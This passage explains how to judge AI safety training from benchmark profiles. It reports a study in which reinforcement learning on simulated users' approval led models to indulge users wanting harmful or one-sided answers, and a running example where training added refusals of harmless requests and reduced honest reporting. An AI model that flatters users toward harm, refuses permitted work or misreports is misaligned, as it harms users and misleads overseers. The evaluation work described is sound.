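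Even a careful reading of a profile may not show how the model will behave after more training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, a study from April 2026, tested whether safety benchmarks could predict this. They trained 11 models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Here the reward was the approval of simulated users, half of whom preferred to hear something harmful or one-sided. The researchers measured how much more a model indulged these users than the others, and compared this with its scores on seven safety benchmarks. A negative correlation means that models with better scores became less harmful:

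| Score before training | Therapy chatbot | Advice on risky behaviour | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment of social groups) | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Other five safety benchmarks | −0.11 to +0.44 | −0.11 to +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.27 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |

Five of the seven benchmarks had no significant correlation with the harm in any setting. Discrim-Eval had two significant correlations, but in opposite directions, so it is not useful as a general warning. Eshuijs and colleagues regard the sycophancy benchmark as the one exception, and only where the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear. Even there, general capability was a slightly stronger predictor of the harm. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did worse on this benchmark, so it may add little to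 a measure of general capability.

With 11 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.6 in either direction to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate relationships. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and real users may reward different behaviour. But the effect of capability changed direction between settings, which is a good reason to repeat the safety tests after further training instead of relying on earlier scores.

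### The verdicts on the running example

The table shows the rules applied to the fine-tuned model. The "targets" are the first seven benchmarks, from jailbreaks to sycophancy, which the safety training was meant to improve.

| Rule | Result | Verdict on the safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change | −0.83 points | Worse |
| Median change | +1 point | Better |
| Interquartile mean | +1.17 points | Better |
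| Geometric mean of ratios | −1.1% | Worse |
| Mean headroom closed | −7.5% | Worse |
| Harmonic mean of the scores | From 73.1 to 72.3 | Worse |
| Lowest score | 58 before and after | No change |
| Geometric mean of headroom closed, all twelve | 0 | No credit |
| The same, over improved benchmarks only, times the share that improved | +4.2% | Better |
| Latent ability score | −0.023 | Very slightly worse |
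| Win count | 9 to 3 | Better |
| Mean win rate, these two models only | 0.75 against 0.25 | Better |
| Sign, Wilcoxon and t-tests | p = 0.15, 0.33 and 0.56 | Undecided |
| Significant differences only | No gains, two losses | Worse |
| Targets, with overlap gates on knowledge, mathematics and instruction following | 6.1% of headroom closed, all gates passed | Accept |
| The same, with overlap gates on harmless requests and honest reporting | Fails on harmless requests | Reject |
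| The same, with a direct test of each difference | Fails on both | Reject |
| Non-inferiority on all twelve, two-point margin | One of twelve passes | Reject |
| Pareto improvement, observed scores | Nine rises, three falls | Neither version is better |
| Full profile | Two clear losses, no clear gain | Depends on the use |

A developer who followed Chen and colleagues' main design would use only knowledge, mathematics and instruction following as gates, and would accept the model. The developer would reject it if the two neglected behaviours were also gates.

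The model's intended use matters less in judging this profile of results than it might. The loss in honest reporting would not affect a chatbot without tools, but its users would still meet the extra refusals. Scores on the seven targets rose by an average of 1.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to +3.6 if we treat the benchmarks as independent. Because that interval includes zero, there is no clear gain to weigh against the losses, whether or not the model has tools.

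### An order for the decision

A developer can combine gates with a full profile, provided that the steps come in the right order.

1. **Name the harms and the margins.** Before seeing any results, the developer writes down which harm the intervention should reduce, which behaviours must not get worse and how large a loss would be tolerable. In the running example, it might allow at most five more refusals per hundred harmless requests, and a two-point loss in honest reporting.

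2. **Fix the suite.** It should measure the target in several ways, with at least one held-out test, and include over-refusal, ordinary usefulness and harms that the intervention was not meant to affect. The developer also checks that each benchmark is large enough for its margin. If one is too small, as the set of agent tasks is here, it adds items or says openly that a larger loss is possible.

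3. **Test.** Both versions answer the same items under the same conditions, and the developer records every variant and run. It retests suspicious falls on fresh items. If it chose the new version from many candidates, it scores that version again on items that played no part in the choice.

4. **Show every loss.** The report lists each benchmark's change with its interval before giving any average or win count. It separates losses that are clearly beyond the margin, losses that are clearly within it and results that are too uncertain to tell.

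5. **Decide.** The gates come first. If the model fails one, the developer keeps the old version or explains publicly why it is overriding its own margin. It then weighs the remaining gains and losses for the uses it has in mind. In the running example, the 95 per cent interval for harmless requests runs from −14.9 to −5.1, so the loss is clearly greater than the five points allowed. The developer should keep the old version and revise the training.
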